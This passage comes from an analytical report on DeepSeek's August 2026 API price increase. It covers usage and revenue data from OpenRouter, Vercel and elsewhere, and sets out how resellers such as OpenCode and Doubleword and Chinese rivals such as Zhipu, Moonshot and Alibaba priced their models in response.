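| 3–9 August | 8.83 | 5.88 | not released | 69 | 2.92 | Song |
| 10–16 August | about 11.2 | about 4.8 | not released | about 75 | 3.67 | Eastmoney |
| 17–23 August | 11.6 | 5.46 | not released | 93.3 | 1.90 | Eastmoney |
| 24–30 August | 12.3 | not given | not released | 113 | 2.44 | Song |
| 31 August–6 September | not given | not given | not released | not given | 2.59 | none |
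| 7–13 September | about 11.5 | not given | about 5.0 | 127 | 2.94 | Song, Yicai Global |
| 14–20 September | 9.44 | not given | 15.8 | 129 | 5.10 | Song |

In the first week of the new prices, developers on OpenRouter used slightly more V4-Flash than the week before, but DeepSeek's own servers processed 48% fewer tokens. Other hosts made up the difference. Including the V4-Pro preview, DeepSeek's models processed about 19 trillion tokens in each week, and the share handled by DeepSeek's own servers fell from about 20% to 10%. Some of this shift may have happened automatically, because OpenRouter can choose the host for a request partly by price.

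Use of DeepSeek's own servers fell over a few days. It dropped by 11% from Sunday 16 August to Monday 17 August, whereas in each of the two previous weeks it had risen by about a third from Sunday to Monday. By Wednesday 19 August it was 66% below the previous Wednesday. It then more than quadrupled, from 206 billion tokens on 24 August to 876 billion on 26 August, and was back to 193 billion by 28 August. Such large swings without a change in list prices are another reason not to conclude much from one day on OpenCode.

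V4-Pro's figures are harder to interpret. Usage of the preview version fell by 32% to 1.85 trillion tokens in the week of the increase, and the model then dropped out of OpenRouter's published list, which covers about nine models. But the official version had just come out, and OpenRouter counts it separately. The official version wasn't on the list either, so it could have processed up to 1.85 trillion tokens that week, enough to offset the whole fall. Some developers valued V4-Pro enough to object in September to DeepSeek's plan to withdraw it. By 27 November, V4-Pro accounted for 0.4% of the tokens DeepSeek processed on OpenRouter, according to Vantage.

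Total use of OpenRouter rose by 24% in the week of the price increase, but use of DeepSeek's models did not grow with it, so their share fell from about 25% to 20%. Much of the growth came from Ox Alpha, a free, anonymous model that later turned out to be Zhipu's. Use of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, whose price Xiaomi had cut in May to match DeepSeek's, rose by 162% to 9.94 trillion tokens. Some developers may have chosen it because DeepSeek had become more expensive, but its use had been falling sharply in the weeks before, so part of the rise was a recovery.

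#### An estimate of elasticity

Vantage also estimates what customers paid DeepSeek through OpenRouter. Its daily figures add up to about $182,000 for 10–16 August and $211,000 for the following week, an increase of 16%. On those estimates, the average price per million tokens rose by 124%, from 5 cents to 11 cents, while use fell by 48%, which gives an elasticity of about −0.4.

The gain soon disappeared. Over the three weeks to 6 September, use averaged 37% less than in the week before the increase, and estimated payments averaged $181,000 a week, almost exactly the old level. These numbers are rough, because Vantage infers payments from an assumed mix of models. Its estimate for DeepSeek drops from $146,400 on 27 July to $27,300 the next day, even though use rose. The week before the increase is also a high baseline, because of the new V4-Pro and any last-minute rush.

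Even so, the fall in use is large enough to cast doubt on Liang's claim if the claim is about DeepSeek's own sales. The claim may still hold for total token use, but the steady V4-Flash totals do not test this well because customers who moved to a cheaper host avoided much of the price increase. DeepSeek's direct customers, whom OpenRouter's figures exclude, may also have reacted less than OpenRouter's customers, who can change hosts without opening a new account or rewriting their software.

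#### After the September price cut

On 10 September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash at lower prices than V4-Flash. OpenRouter traffic to DeepSeek's own servers rose from 191 billion tokens on the 9th to 763 billion on the 11th. The following week's total was higher than before the August price increase, though almost a third of it came on a single Saturday. Yicai reported that in late October DeepSeek had the most-used model on OpenRouter for a third week running. By 1 November four DeepSeek models accounted for 35.9% of all tokens there, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化* ("Weekly token ranking: DeepSeek takes a quarter of the platform").

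Customers evidently hadn't abandoned DeepSeek for good. But V4.1-Flash was better as well as cheaper, so it is unclear from its success how many would have come back for the lower price alone.

### Vercel's figures

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, runs a similar service called AI Gateway, which it says mostly carries requests from finished products. DeepSeek accounted for 22.6% of the gateway's tokens in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). In July, DeepSeek overtook Google to become the second-largest developer by volume, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Plushcap's summary of that report put DeepSeek's share at about a quarter. In September, its share of tokens was 58%, according to TMTPost, but its share of customer spending was only 6.6%.

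DeepSeek's share therefore more than doubled between July and September, so a lasting move away from its models is very unlikely, at least among Vercel's customers. This doesn't rule out a fall in late August, because the September figure covers nine days at the August prices and three weeks with V4.1-Flash on sale. The share also depends on how much customers used other models, and it may include DeepSeek models that other companies hosted.

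The spending figure is better evidence of how cheap DeepSeek remained. If DeepSeek accounted for 58% of tokens but 6.6% of spending, its average token cost about a twentieth as much as the average token from other models. Those other models include expensive US ones, so the comparison does not show whether DeepSeek was cheaper than its closest competitors.

### What the revenue figures can show

In the first seven months of 2026, before the increase, DeepSeek took in 475 million yuan ($70.7 million), about ten times its revenue for all of 2025, and made a net loss of 715 million yuan (about $106 million), according to a report in The Information that Nolan (2026) summarised in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*. Its API had a gross margin of 82.9%, meaning that the direct cost of serving customers, which excludes research, was about 17 cents of each dollar they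 paid.

This contradicts an industry estimate in China Entrepreneur that V4-Flash had probably been selling for less than it cost to run. The margin is an average over several models and price lists, so one model could have lost money, but the API as a whole did not. The high margin also meant that if DeepSeek had doubled every price and its cost per token had stayed the same, API use could have fallen by 55% before gross profit dropped below its old level.

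Later figures are annualised, which usually means one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The Information reported in July that DeepSeek's annualised revenue was close to $500 million, and The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan* gave a range of $400 million to $500 million. The research firm Sacra estimates it at $450 million in July, $500 million in August and $1 billion in September. TMTPost cited media reports that the annualised figure had passed $1 billion.

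Sacra writes that customer demand held up after the increase, but its August revenue estimate is hard to reconcile with that. If revenue ran at July's rate until 16 August, it would have needed to run about 23% higher from the 17th to reach the estimated $500 million for the month. The example V4-Flash bill had risen by 94% even off-peak, so customers with that mix whose spending rose by 23% would have been buying over a third fewer tokens. This calculation is rough, since it rests on a round estimate and a simple assumption, but the result is in line with the fall on OpenRouter.

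Most of September's doubling in revenue came after the price cut. At V4.1-Flash's prices, as Song reported them, the same 100 million tokens cost 1.3 times as much off-peak as they had on V4-Flash at its old prices, and 2.6 times as much at peak. If customers had bought only V4.1-Flash and kept the same mix, revenue of 2.2 times July's would mean they used between 0.9 and 1.7 times as many tokens as in July. DeepSeek had probably recovered most or all of its lost volume by then, at prices well below those it had introduced on 17 August.

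## What did resellers of DeepSeek's models do?

In the first week of the new prices, other companies' servers processed about 90% of the DeepSeek tokens that developers used through OpenRouter. Some resellers copied DeepSeek's increase to the minute, while others stayed far below it. Much depended on what each reseller had to pay for:

- Gateways forward requests to DeepSeek and pay its rates, so their costs rose as soon as DeepSeek's prices did.
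- Hosts run the open weights on chips they own or rent. The increase didn't change their costs, but it let them charge more without losing customers to DeepSeek.
- Subscriptions offer a fixed amount of use for a monthly fee. If the seller buys its tokens from DeepSeek, it must absorb an increase, raise the fee or shrink the allowance.

Some companies do more than one of these. A gateway may send requests to a host when DeepSeek's servers are full, for example.

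### Gateways with one price all day

Peak and off-peak pricing was awkward for gateways that charged the same price at all hours. APIYI (2026), one such gateway, considered three options: pass on both of DeepSeek's rates, charge everyone the off-peak rate, or charge everyone the peak rate. It chose the peak rate, starting at the same time as DeepSeek.

APIYI decided against passing on DeepSeek's separate peak and off-peak rates because the same job would cost twice as much at 10am as at 3am, which would make it hard for customers to budget. Its billing software also couldn't change rates by the hour. Charging the off-peak rate all day would have meant selling at half its cost during the Chinese working day, when its customers were busiest.

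A flat price between the two rates would probably not have lasted. A gateway whose traffic was spread evenly over the day would pay DeepSeek about 65% of the peak rate on average, and could break even by charging that. But customers who worked at night could go directly to DeepSeek and pay 50% of the peak rate. Daytime customers would stay because they were getting a discount, and the gateway's average cost would climb towards the peak rate.

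APIYI also had to pay for backup suppliers. DeepSeek let each account run at most 500 V4-Pro requests or 2,500 V4-Flash requests at once and rejected any beyond that. A gateway uses one account for hundreds of customers, so it can easily reach that limit during working hours. DeepSeek would raise the limit on request at no charge, but approval took time. Until then, APIYI sent the overflow to Alibaba Cloud and to BytePlus, ByteDance's international cloud service, both of which cost it noticeably more than DeepSeek.

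APIYI said that it needed the peak price to cover the cost of these suppliers and that it took no margin. Whether that is true depends on how often it used them. When it sent a request to DeepSeek at night, it charged twice what it paid, before any bonus credit customers got for topping up their accounts.

Flat prices also worked against DeepSeek's aim of moving work out of busy hours. APIYI told its customers not to reschedule their jobs, because doing so would save them no money.

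### Chinese cloud companies

Tencent Cloud raised its prices at the same time as DeepSeek. CloudBase, Tencent Cloud's platform for building apps, set new prices from midnight on 17 August, Beijing time, in its *Notice on DeepSeek-V4 Series Model Price Adjustment* (2026). Its peak prices for V4-Pro matched DeepSeek's rates in Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026), and its V4-Flash prices and peak hours also matched DeepSeek's.

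CloudBase labelled both models "Direct from Original Vendor", which suggests it was forwarding requests to DeepSeek. That would explain why a company with its own data centres copied DeepSeek's prices exactly.

CloudBase applied the increase even to customers who had already paid, recalculating the remainder of their prepaid orders at the new rates. Anyone who objected could stop using the service or apply for a refund before the 17th.

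Alibaba Cloud reportedly raised its prices for DeepSeek's models too, and Huawei Cloud and ByteDance's Volcano Engine reportedly announced dates for their own increases. A cloud company that ran the weights on its own chips didn't have to match DeepSeek's increase, but computing power was scarce, so it had little reason to charge much less. APIYI wrote that Alibaba Cloud and BytePlus had consistently cost it more than DeepSeek, so moving to a large Chinese cloud was not an obvious way to avoid the increase.

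### OpenCode's shrinking allowances

OpenCode, the coding agent on which DeepSeek use reportedly fell by more than half in a day, sells a $10-a-month subscription called Go. Go gives subscribers a monthly dollar allowance for each model and deducts each request at the model's list price. Subscribers can spend up to a fifth of the allowance in any five hours, and OpenCode estimates how many requests that covers.

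According to early reports, OpenCode's limit per five hours fell from about 63,300 requests to 3,800 for V4-Flash, and from 3,450 to 1,050 for V4-Pro. OpenCode's own pages confirm the V4-Pro figures, but the normal V4-Flash limit fell by less. OpenCode's *Go* page listed 31,650 V4-Flash requests at the old prices, and OpenCode listed 7,600 after the increase. The 63,300 figure came from a temporary promotion that doubled the limit.

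The 3,800 figure fits either a $15 allowance at off-peak prices or a $30 allowance at peak prices. OpenCode cut its V4-Flash limit and raised it a day later amid complaints from subscribers, so it probably cut the allowance from $60 to $15 and then settled on $30. *OpenCode Go's New Pricing, Explained*, by LLM Gateway, which sells a competing plan, also lists OpenCode's allowances as $30 for V4-Flash and $15 for V4-Pro.

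| OpenCode's list | Flash model | Monthly allowance | Flash requests per five hours | V4-Pro requests per five hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 17 August | V4-Flash | $60 | 31,650 | 3,450 |
| After the August increase | V4-Flash | $30 | 7,600 | 1,050 |
| After the September cut | V4-Flash | $30 | 13,000 | 1,050 |
| After the September cut | V4.1-Flash | $15 | 6,500 | 1,050 |
| Later in the autumn | V4.1-Flash | $100 | 43,330 | 1,050 |

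DeepSeek's prices account for only about half of the fall in V4-Flash requests from 31,650 to 7,600. OpenCode's typical V4-Flash request contains about 70,000 tokens of cache-hit input and only a few hundred tokens each of new input and output. The off-peak cost of that request roughly doubled, from 0.038 cents to 0.079 cents, and OpenCode also halved the model's allowance. V4-Pro's allowance stayed at $15, so its requests fell entirely because of DeepSeek's prices.

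The request estimates also assume off-peak prices. In peak hours, a subscriber would have got about half as many, or roughly 520 V4-Pro requests in five hours. OpenCode designed Go mainly for users outside China, many of whom work in DeepSeek's off-peak hours.

OpenCode gave subscribers $60 of use for $10 on most models. It wrote that bulk discounts and reserved processors made this possible, and that it offered less use of models for which it had no such deal. LLM Gateway called this six-to-one ratio the best of any flat coding plan it knew of, and put its own plan at about three to one. OpenCode's August cut lowered the ratio for V4-Flash to three to one.

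Subscribers who reached a limit could switch to a free model, pay from a separate balance, or choose another model on the plan. OpenCode still sold Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 at DeepSeek's old V4-Flash prices and with a $60 allowance, enough for about 30,100 requests per five hours. That was four times as many as for V4-Flash, although the plan had allowed nearly the same number for both models before August.

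After DeepSeek cut its prices on 10 September, OpenCode's *Go* page listed 13,000 V4-Flash requests. By OpenCode's count, DeepSeek use on OpenCode rose from 3.7 trillion tokens on 9 September to 12 trillion on 17 September. Later in the autumn, according to the *Go* page, OpenCode gave subscribers $100 of V4.1-Flash a month, enough for more requests than the normal V4-Flash limit before August.

Most of that recovery came from OpenCode's larger allowance. A typical V4.1-Flash request still cost about a fifth more than a V4-Flash request had before the increase. OpenCode may have negotiated a discount or found cheaper processors, since it generally gives those reasons for larger allowances. V4-Pro stayed at 1,050 requests.

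### Hosts that ran the weights themselves

A host has no training costs to recover and may have spare processors, while DeepSeek had more customers than it could serve. Even at DeepSeek's old prices, which gave it a gross margin of 82.9%, a host with costs five times as high could have broken even if it sold a similar mix of models and tokens.

Chip costs limit how low each host can set its prices. Processing many customers' requests together lowers the cost per token but can slow the answers, so a host that promises quick replies gives up some of this saving. Some hosts also cut costs by rounding the model's internal numbers more coarsely, which can change its answers.

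Caching is harder to match because a host has to send each customer's next request to a server that can reach the stored text. OpenCode therefore asks coding agents to attach the same session number to every request in a conversation. Hosts often charge several times DeepSeek's rate for cache-hit input, even when their other prices are lower.

Doubleword matched DeepSeek's prices for V4-Pro but undercut its price for V4-Flash output. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* page lists immediate use at $1.32 for cache-miss input and $3.96 for output, the same as DeepSeek's peak rates. Work that can wait up to 24 hours is half price, which matches DeepSeek's off-peak rates. Doubleword probably based these prices on DeepSeek's, since the two companies are unlikely to have identical costs. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* page lists output at less than a third of DeepSeek's August off-peak rate.

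The table compares these prices with DeepSeek's August rates, in US dollars per million tokens. The last two columns show the total cost of the two earlier 100-million-token examples, a mixed job with 90 million cache hits and a coding agent with 98 million.

| Seller and model | Cache-hit input | Cache-miss input | Output | Mixed job | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, peak | 0.0147 | 0.44 | 1.32 | $7.48 | $2.76 |
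| DeepSeek V4-Flash, off-peak | 0.0073 | 0.22 | 0.66 | $3.74 | $1.38 |
| Doubleword V4-Flash, immediate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.18 | $2.88 | $2.19 |
| Doubleword V4-Flash, within 24 hours | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | $1.48 | $1.10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, peak | 0.044 | 1.32 | 3.96 | $22.44 | $8.27 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, off-peak | 0.022 | 0.66 | 1.98 | $11.22 | $4.14 |
| Doubleword V4-Pro, immediate | 0.13 | 1.32 | 3.96 | $30.18 | $16.70 |
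| Doubleword V4-Pro, within 24 hours | 0.07 | 0.66 | 1.98 | $15.54 | $8.84 |

Doubleword's V4-Pro looks no more expensive than DeepSeek's at peak hours, but the coding agent would cost twice as much to run there because of Doubleword's cache-hit price. Its V4-Flash is cheaper than DeepSeek's at any hour for the mixed job, but only during DeepSeek's peak hours for the coding agent. Its rate for answers within 24 hours is lower still, but an agent that needs each answer before its next step can't wait that long. Doubleword also warns that its capacity for immediate processing is limited, because it mainly sells delayed processing.

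When DeepSeek announced the increase, DeepInfra, another host, was charging $0.08 for V4-Flash's cache-miss input, $0.016 for cache-hit input and $0.18 for output. The coding agent would cost $1.78 at those rates, compared with $0.62 at DeepSeek's old prices, so before August an agent's owner had a strong reason to buy from DeepSeek directly. At DeepSeek's new peak prices, DeepInfra was about a third cheaper.

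### Why prices on OpenRouter kept changing

Each host on OpenRouter sets its own price, so a website that tracks one price per model can show a change when a host joins, leaves or runs a promotion, even if DeepSeek does nothing. On 20 November, overfeed.news' *DeepSeek raises OpenRouter prices on three V4 models* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had raised V4-Pro's output price from $4.44 to $9.50. The $9.50 almost certainly came from another host, because DeepSeek's own peak price was $3.96 on the list OpenCode published that autumn.

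The tracker's earlier figures for V4-Flash are just as hard to explain as decisions by DeepSeek:

| Date | Input price | Output price |
|---|---|---|
| Before 26 October | $0.044 | $0.133 |
| 26 October | $0.44 | $1.32 |
| 28 October | $0.119 | $0.238 |
| 4 November | $0.059 | $0.30 |
| 17 November | $0.06 | $0.18 |
| 20 November | $0.10 | $0.30 |

The prices on 26 October are DeepSeek's August peak rates, which it stopped charging in September when it cut V4-Flash's peak prices to $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output. Another seller may still have been charging the August rates, and the tracker may have picked up its price for two days.

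V4-Pro's listing changed in a similar way on 1 November. It had matched DeepSeek's off-peak rates of $0.66 for input and $1.98 for output, then moved to about $0.12 and $4.00. The input price fell about sixfold while the output price doubled, which looks more like a switch from one host's price list to another's than a change to a single host's prices. V4.1-Flash's listing moved to DeepSeek's off-peak rates on 13 November and away from them the next day.

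Overfeed.news counted 42 price changes for V4-Flash in 91 days, far more than DeepSeek made to its own price list. Customers can also misjudge their bills from the site's headline figure. At the V4-Pro prices it reported on 20 November, a host with a high output price would charge about $0.70 for a job with 1 million tokens of new input and 50,000 of output, because its input price was so low. DeepSeek would charge $0.76 for the same job off-peak and $1.52 at peak.

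## How did Chinese competitors respond?

Chinese competitors made most of their price increases before August, and afterwards they mostly held their list prices or cut them. Further increases would have fitted a prediction that China Entrepreneur made on 7 August, the day after DeepSeek warned of its increase. The magazine argued that the whole industry would benefit because rivals had not dared to raise prices much while DeepSeek stayed so cheap, and now they could.

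The table covers nine competitors. Paired prices are for cache-miss input and output, in US dollars per million tokens, with yuan in brackets. Dollar prices are converted at 6.82 yuan to the dollar, except for Qwen4-Max, which has a list price in dollars.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–April | Zhipu | Three API increases | Up |
| March | Tencent | HY2.0 Instruct input from 0.12 (0.8) to 0.66 (4.505) | Up |
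| March | Alibaba, Baidu | AI computing up by 5–34% and 5–30% | Up |
| By late May | ByteDance | 15-second Seedance 2.0 video from $0.10 (0.65 yuan) to about $0.73 (5 yuan) | Up |
| 27 May and June | Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent, MiniMax | Cuts after DeepSeek's spring discount | Down |
| 23 June | ByteDance | Doubao 2.1 Pro at 0.88 and 4.40 (6 and 30) | New model |
| Mid-July | Moonshot | Kimi K3 at 2.93 and 14.66 (20 and 100) | Up |
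| 6 August | DeepSeek | Warning of a "significant" increase | |
| 19 August | Zhipu | GLM-5.3 at 1.17 and 4.11 (8 and 28) | Held |
| 26 August | Zhipu | GLM-5.3-Flash at 0.12 and 0.41 (0.8 and 2.8) | New cheap model |
| 26 August | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash at 0.12 and 0.40 (0.8 and 2.7) | New cheap model |
| 18 September | Zhipu | GLM-5.3-FlashX at 2.5 times the Flash price | New faster version |
| 15 October | StepFun | Step 5 Preview at its predecessor's price | Held |
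| 19 October | MiniMax | M3.1 Flash at 0.15 and 0.59 (1 and 4) | Held |
| 24 October | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1.91 and 9.97 (13 and 68) | Down by a third |
| 16 November | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max at 1.50 and 4.50 | Down by a quarter |
| 2 December | Zhipu | GLM-5.4 at its predecessor's price | Held |

The table has no entries after 6 August for Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance or Xiaomi, so the test uses only the other five companies. Tencent Cloud charged more for DeepSeek's models from 17 August, but it was passing on DeepSeek's prices.

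### Increases that came before DeepSeek's

Zhipu began raising its API prices in February and had increased them by about 83% by the end of March. Usage still rose by 400% over the same period, China Entrepreneur reported. Zhipu raised prices a third time in April, when it released GLM-5.1, according to Zimubang's *智谱 VS Deepseek，两条分叉的自进化树* (2026) ("Zhipu v. DeepSeek, two diverging trees of self-evolution"). Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that long reliance on low prices was bad for the industry.

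Tencent made its largest increase in March, when it raised the input price of its HY2.0 Instruct model by 463%, according to figures in Cyzone's *智谱悄悄上架天猫* (2026) ("Zhipu quietly opens on Tmall"). Yicai counted two increases in Tencent Cloud's API fees by August, but China Entrepreneur described the later one as a 5% rise in the price of computing products. Alibaba's and Baidu's increases in March were also for computing. The cloud companies blamed demand and the cost of hardware.

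ByteDance raised the price of video generation three times in less than a month, as Zhidongxi's *集体涨价，大模型开始找你“要钱”* (2026) ("Prices rise together as AI models start asking you for money") reported in May. Video generation uses far more computing power than text. In June, ByteDance launched Doubao 2.1 Pro at five times V4-Pro's output price at the time. The smaller Doubao 2.1 Turbo cost half as much as the Pro, according to ifeng Tech's *豆包大模型2.1 Pro发布* (2026) ("Doubao 2.1 Pro released").

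Moonshot made the boldest move, pricing K3's output at 100 yuan, more than three times the price of its predecessor, K2.6. The company explained that a smarter model doing more complex work used enormous resources. DeepSeek had announced its June plan for a peak-hour surcharge before K3 launched, which might have encouraged Moonshot. But the plan would have raised V4-Pro's output price to only 12 yuan, so it did little to justify charging 100.

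DeepSeek's increase may still have helped its rivals by reducing the pressure on them to cut prices, although these dates can't show that. When DeepSeek released the V4 previews on 24 April, Zhipu's shares fell by more than 9%. Zimubang attributed the fall to the contrast between DeepSeek's strong, cheap, open model and Zhipu's rising prices. If DeepSeek had stayed as cheap in August, Zhipu might have had to reverse some of its earlier increases. DeepSeek's increase may therefore partly explain why rivals' prices held steady after August.

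### Zhipu's flagship and its cheap alternative

Zhipu had the clearest opportunity to follow DeepSeek. It released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, the day after DeepSeek published its new prices, without saying whether its own price would change, as Lü noted in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (2026) ("GLM-5.3 focuses on coding and cybersecurity rather than trillions of parameters"). When the API opened on 19 August, two days after DeepSeek's increase took effect, GLM-5.3 cost the same as GLM-5.2, according to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.3 API即日起正式上线* (2026) ("Zhipu: GLM-5.3 API now available").

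GLM-5.3 was GLM-5.2 with further training, so Zhipu had little reason to charge more to cover running costs. But DeepSeek raised its price for the official V4-Pro, which was also just its preview with further training. Zhipu kept its price the same again on 2 December for GLM-5.4, which has a new architecture, according to ITHome's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) ("GLM-5.4 API launches at its predecessor's price").

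Zhipu relaunched its coding subscription on 31 July, before DeepSeek's warning, with plans from 118 yuan ($17) a month, as ifeng Tech reported in *智谱GLM Coding Plan订阅回归* (2026) ("Zhipu's GLM Coding Plan returns"). On 2 September, the cheapest plan still cost 118 yuan on Alibaba's shopping site Tmall. A launch discount of 20% to 30% on longer subscriptions had ended by then, on a date Zhipu had set in July.

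On 26 August Zhipu also tried to win customers from V4-Flash. It revealed that Ox Alpha, the free, anonymous model that had become popular on OpenRouter, was GLM-5.3-Flash, and priced it at a tenth of GLM-5.3. LatePost's *智谱推出对标DeepSeek的轻量旗舰模型，由10万国产卡支持* ("Zhipu launches a light flagship to match DeepSeek's, backed by 100,000 Chinese chips") described the model as a direct competitor to V4-Flash and argued that the demand DeepSeek had lost was an opening for other Chinese companies. Its evidence was the fall in V4-Flash use on OpenCode, which had cut its usage allowances at about the same time.

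LatePost wrote that GLM-5.3-Flash was cheaper than V4-Flash in most ordinary uses, even at DeepSeek's off-peak prices. Its prices for output and uncached input were lower, but it charged 0.23 yuan ($0.034) for cache-hit input, compared with DeepSeek's 0.05 yuan off-peak and 0.1 yuan at peak. The table applies these prices to the earlier mixed job (90% cache hits) and coding agent (98%).

| Model | Mixed job | Coding agent |
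|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, August peak price | $7.48 | $2.76 |
| V4-Flash, August off-peak price | $3.74 | $1.38 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, full price | $4.79 | $3.69 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, half-price offer | $2.40 | $1.84 |

At full price, GLM-5.3-Flash was cheaper than V4-Flash at its off-peak price only if cache hits made up less than about 82% of the tokens (assuming 2% were output). The coding agent would have cost more on GLM-5.3-Flash than on V4-Flash, even at V4-Flash's peak price. During Zhipu's half-price offer, the mixed job cost less on GLM-5.3-Flash than on V4-Flash at any hour. The offer covered the first two weeks, so it was due to end around 10 September, when DeepSeek cut its own prices.

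Zhidongxi's *连夜实测智谱GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) ("An overnight test of Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash") also noted that DeepSeek's cache price was lower, but called GLM-5.3-Flash good value for its ability. The Zhipu model scored as high as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests, and could process images and video.

Zhipu ran the model on a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips, and customers used all its capacity as soon as it opened. The company then added chips and sold a faster version, FlashX, at 2.5 times the price. FlashX offered up to 200 tokens a second, which Zhipu described as a fivefold improvement. Customers could still buy the slower version, although a headline in Securities Times (2026) called the launch a price increase.

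Alibaba introduced Qwen3.8-Flash on the same day as GLM-5.3-Flash and at almost the same price. Securities Times reported that Qwen3.8-Flash had cost nearly 90% less to train than its predecessor. Both models launched nine days after DeepSeek's price increase. That was too soon for either company to have developed a model in response, but both could have chosen the price and date with DeepSeek in mind.

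### Lower list prices in October and November

StepFun, DeepSeek, MiniMax, iFlytek and Moonshot all launched models between 15 and 24 October. Moonshot cut its list price and the other four left theirs unchanged, according to TMTPost. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro cost 35% less than K3 for input and 32% less for output. A high-speed version cost twice as much as the standard one, Zou reported in *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) ("Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro").

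Customers saved much less than this, because the new model used 1.6 to 2.4 times as many tokens as K3 for the same task, according to China Entrepreneur's *Kimi半年三次道歉* (2026) ("Kimi's three apologies in six months"). With prices a third lower and the same mix of tokens, the task would cost 7% to 61% more. Artificial Analysis found almost no change in the cost of an average task, which was $2.11 on K3.1 Pro. The model also scored 11 points higher than K3 on the firm's index, so customers got better work for roughly the same money or somewhat more.

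Some of the extra tokens were wasted. Subscribers complained that the model used up their allowances by starting several helper agents for simple requests, and one developer recorded 42,000 tokens being used after typing only "hello", according to Shuzhi Benliu's *技术至上的kimi，遇到了全球化难题* (2026) ("Technology-first Kimi meets the problem of going global"). Moonshot apologised on 26 October, restored a quarter of subscribers' monthly allowance and said it was starting fewer unnecessary agents and shortening answers.

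Alibaba made a smaller price cut in November but reported a much larger saving per task. It listed Qwen4-Max in Singapore at 25% less than Qwen3.8-Max for both input and output, according to EconoTimes' *Qwen4-Max Pricing in Singapore Undercuts Qwen3.8-Max by 25%* (2026). The price tracker *Qwen4 Max API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed cache-hit input at $0.075.

Qwen4-Max also used fewer tokens. On Alibaba's own test of professional work, the average cost per task fell 58%, from 26.58 yuan ($3.90) to 11.16 yuan ($1.64), as Yang reported in *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* (2026) ("Qwen4-Max officially launches"). The model needed 24% to 35% fewer tokens than its predecessor for the same quality of work, depending on the reasoning setting. Combined with a 25% price cut, that would lower the cost by 43% to 51%. Most of the remaining saving probably came from cache-hit input, whose price Alibaba cut especially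 sharply.

Alibaba had also reportedly been planning licence terms under which large commercial users of Qwen3.8-Max would share their revenue with it. This could raise costs for companies that run the model themselves, without changing Alibaba's list price. DeepSeek's MIT licence requires no such payment.

### How V4-Pro compared with rival flagships

At its new peak price, V4-Pro cost almost the same as Zhipu's flagship. A million cache-miss input tokens plus a million output tokens cost 36 yuan ($5.28) on either model, compared with 120 yuan ($17.60) on K3. Before 17 August, the same tokens had cost 9 yuan ($1.32) on V4-Pro. Zhipu had reached DeepSeek's new price level months earlier, so it had no need to raise its prices in response.

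The similarity disappears when customers reuse a lot of text. LatePost gave GLM-5.3-Flash's prices as exactly a tenth of GLM-5.3's, which puts GLM-5.3's cache-hit input price at 2.3 yuan, nearly eight times V4-Pro's peak rate. The last column below shows what the mixed job costs at each model's list price.

| Model | Cache-hit input | Cache-miss input | Output | Mixed job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, off-peak | 0.022 (0.15) | 0.66 (4.5) | 1.98 (13.5) | $11.22 |
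| V4-Pro, peak | 0.044 (0.3) | 1.32 (9) | 3.96 (27) | $22.44 |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 0.34 (2.3) | 1.17 (8) | 4.11 (28) | $47.95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0.19 (1.3) | 1.91 (13) | 9.97 (68) | $52.35 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 (2), if a tenth of input | 2.93 (20) | 14.66 (100) | about $79 |

Large customers reportedly negotiate private discounts of 50% or more off list prices. At half price, the mixed job would cost about $24 on GLM-5.3, nearly the same as on V4-Pro at peak but more than twice as much as on V4-Pro off-peak. For work with few cache hits, GLM-5.3 at half price would be much cheaper than V4-Pro at peak and about the same as V4-Pro off-peak. A large company could therefore find DeepSeek expensive even if a small developer paying list prices found it cheap. DeepSeek may also have offered discounts, which would widen its price advantage again.

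Private discounts also weaken the evidence from list prices. A company can keep its list prices but offer smaller discounts when contracts are renewed, so some rivals may have followed DeepSeek in raising prices without announcing it. This would fit the executive's complaint to China Entrepreneur that other companies raised prices quietly. Rivals may instead have offered bigger discounts to win DeepSeek's customers.

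### Why rivals made different choices

Moonshot had more demand than it could serve when it raised its price. Two days after launching K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers because requests were close to the limit of what its processors could handle. Its annualised revenue rose from $300 million in June to more than $1 billion in August, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) ("Kimi wants everything, but its chips are limited"). TMTPost put the figure at just under $1 billion in September.

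Revenue therefore rose about as much as the price of output. Moonshot also sells subscriptions and kept older models on sale, but if all its revenue had come from API customers who moved from K2.6 to K3, it could have more than tripled its income while selling roughly the same number of tokens. This is why a company short of processors would choose a high price over more customers.

By October Moonshot had other reasons to lower the price. It aimed for $2 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and had reportedly filed confidentially to list its shares in Hong Kong. At a price a third lower, it would have to sell three times as many tokens to double its revenue. It also faced competition from cheaper models. A million tokens each of input and output cost 16 times as much on K3.1 Pro as on DeepSeek's or MiniMax's newest Flash models at off-peak rates, and Huxiu reported that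 Moonshot was developing a Flash model of its own.

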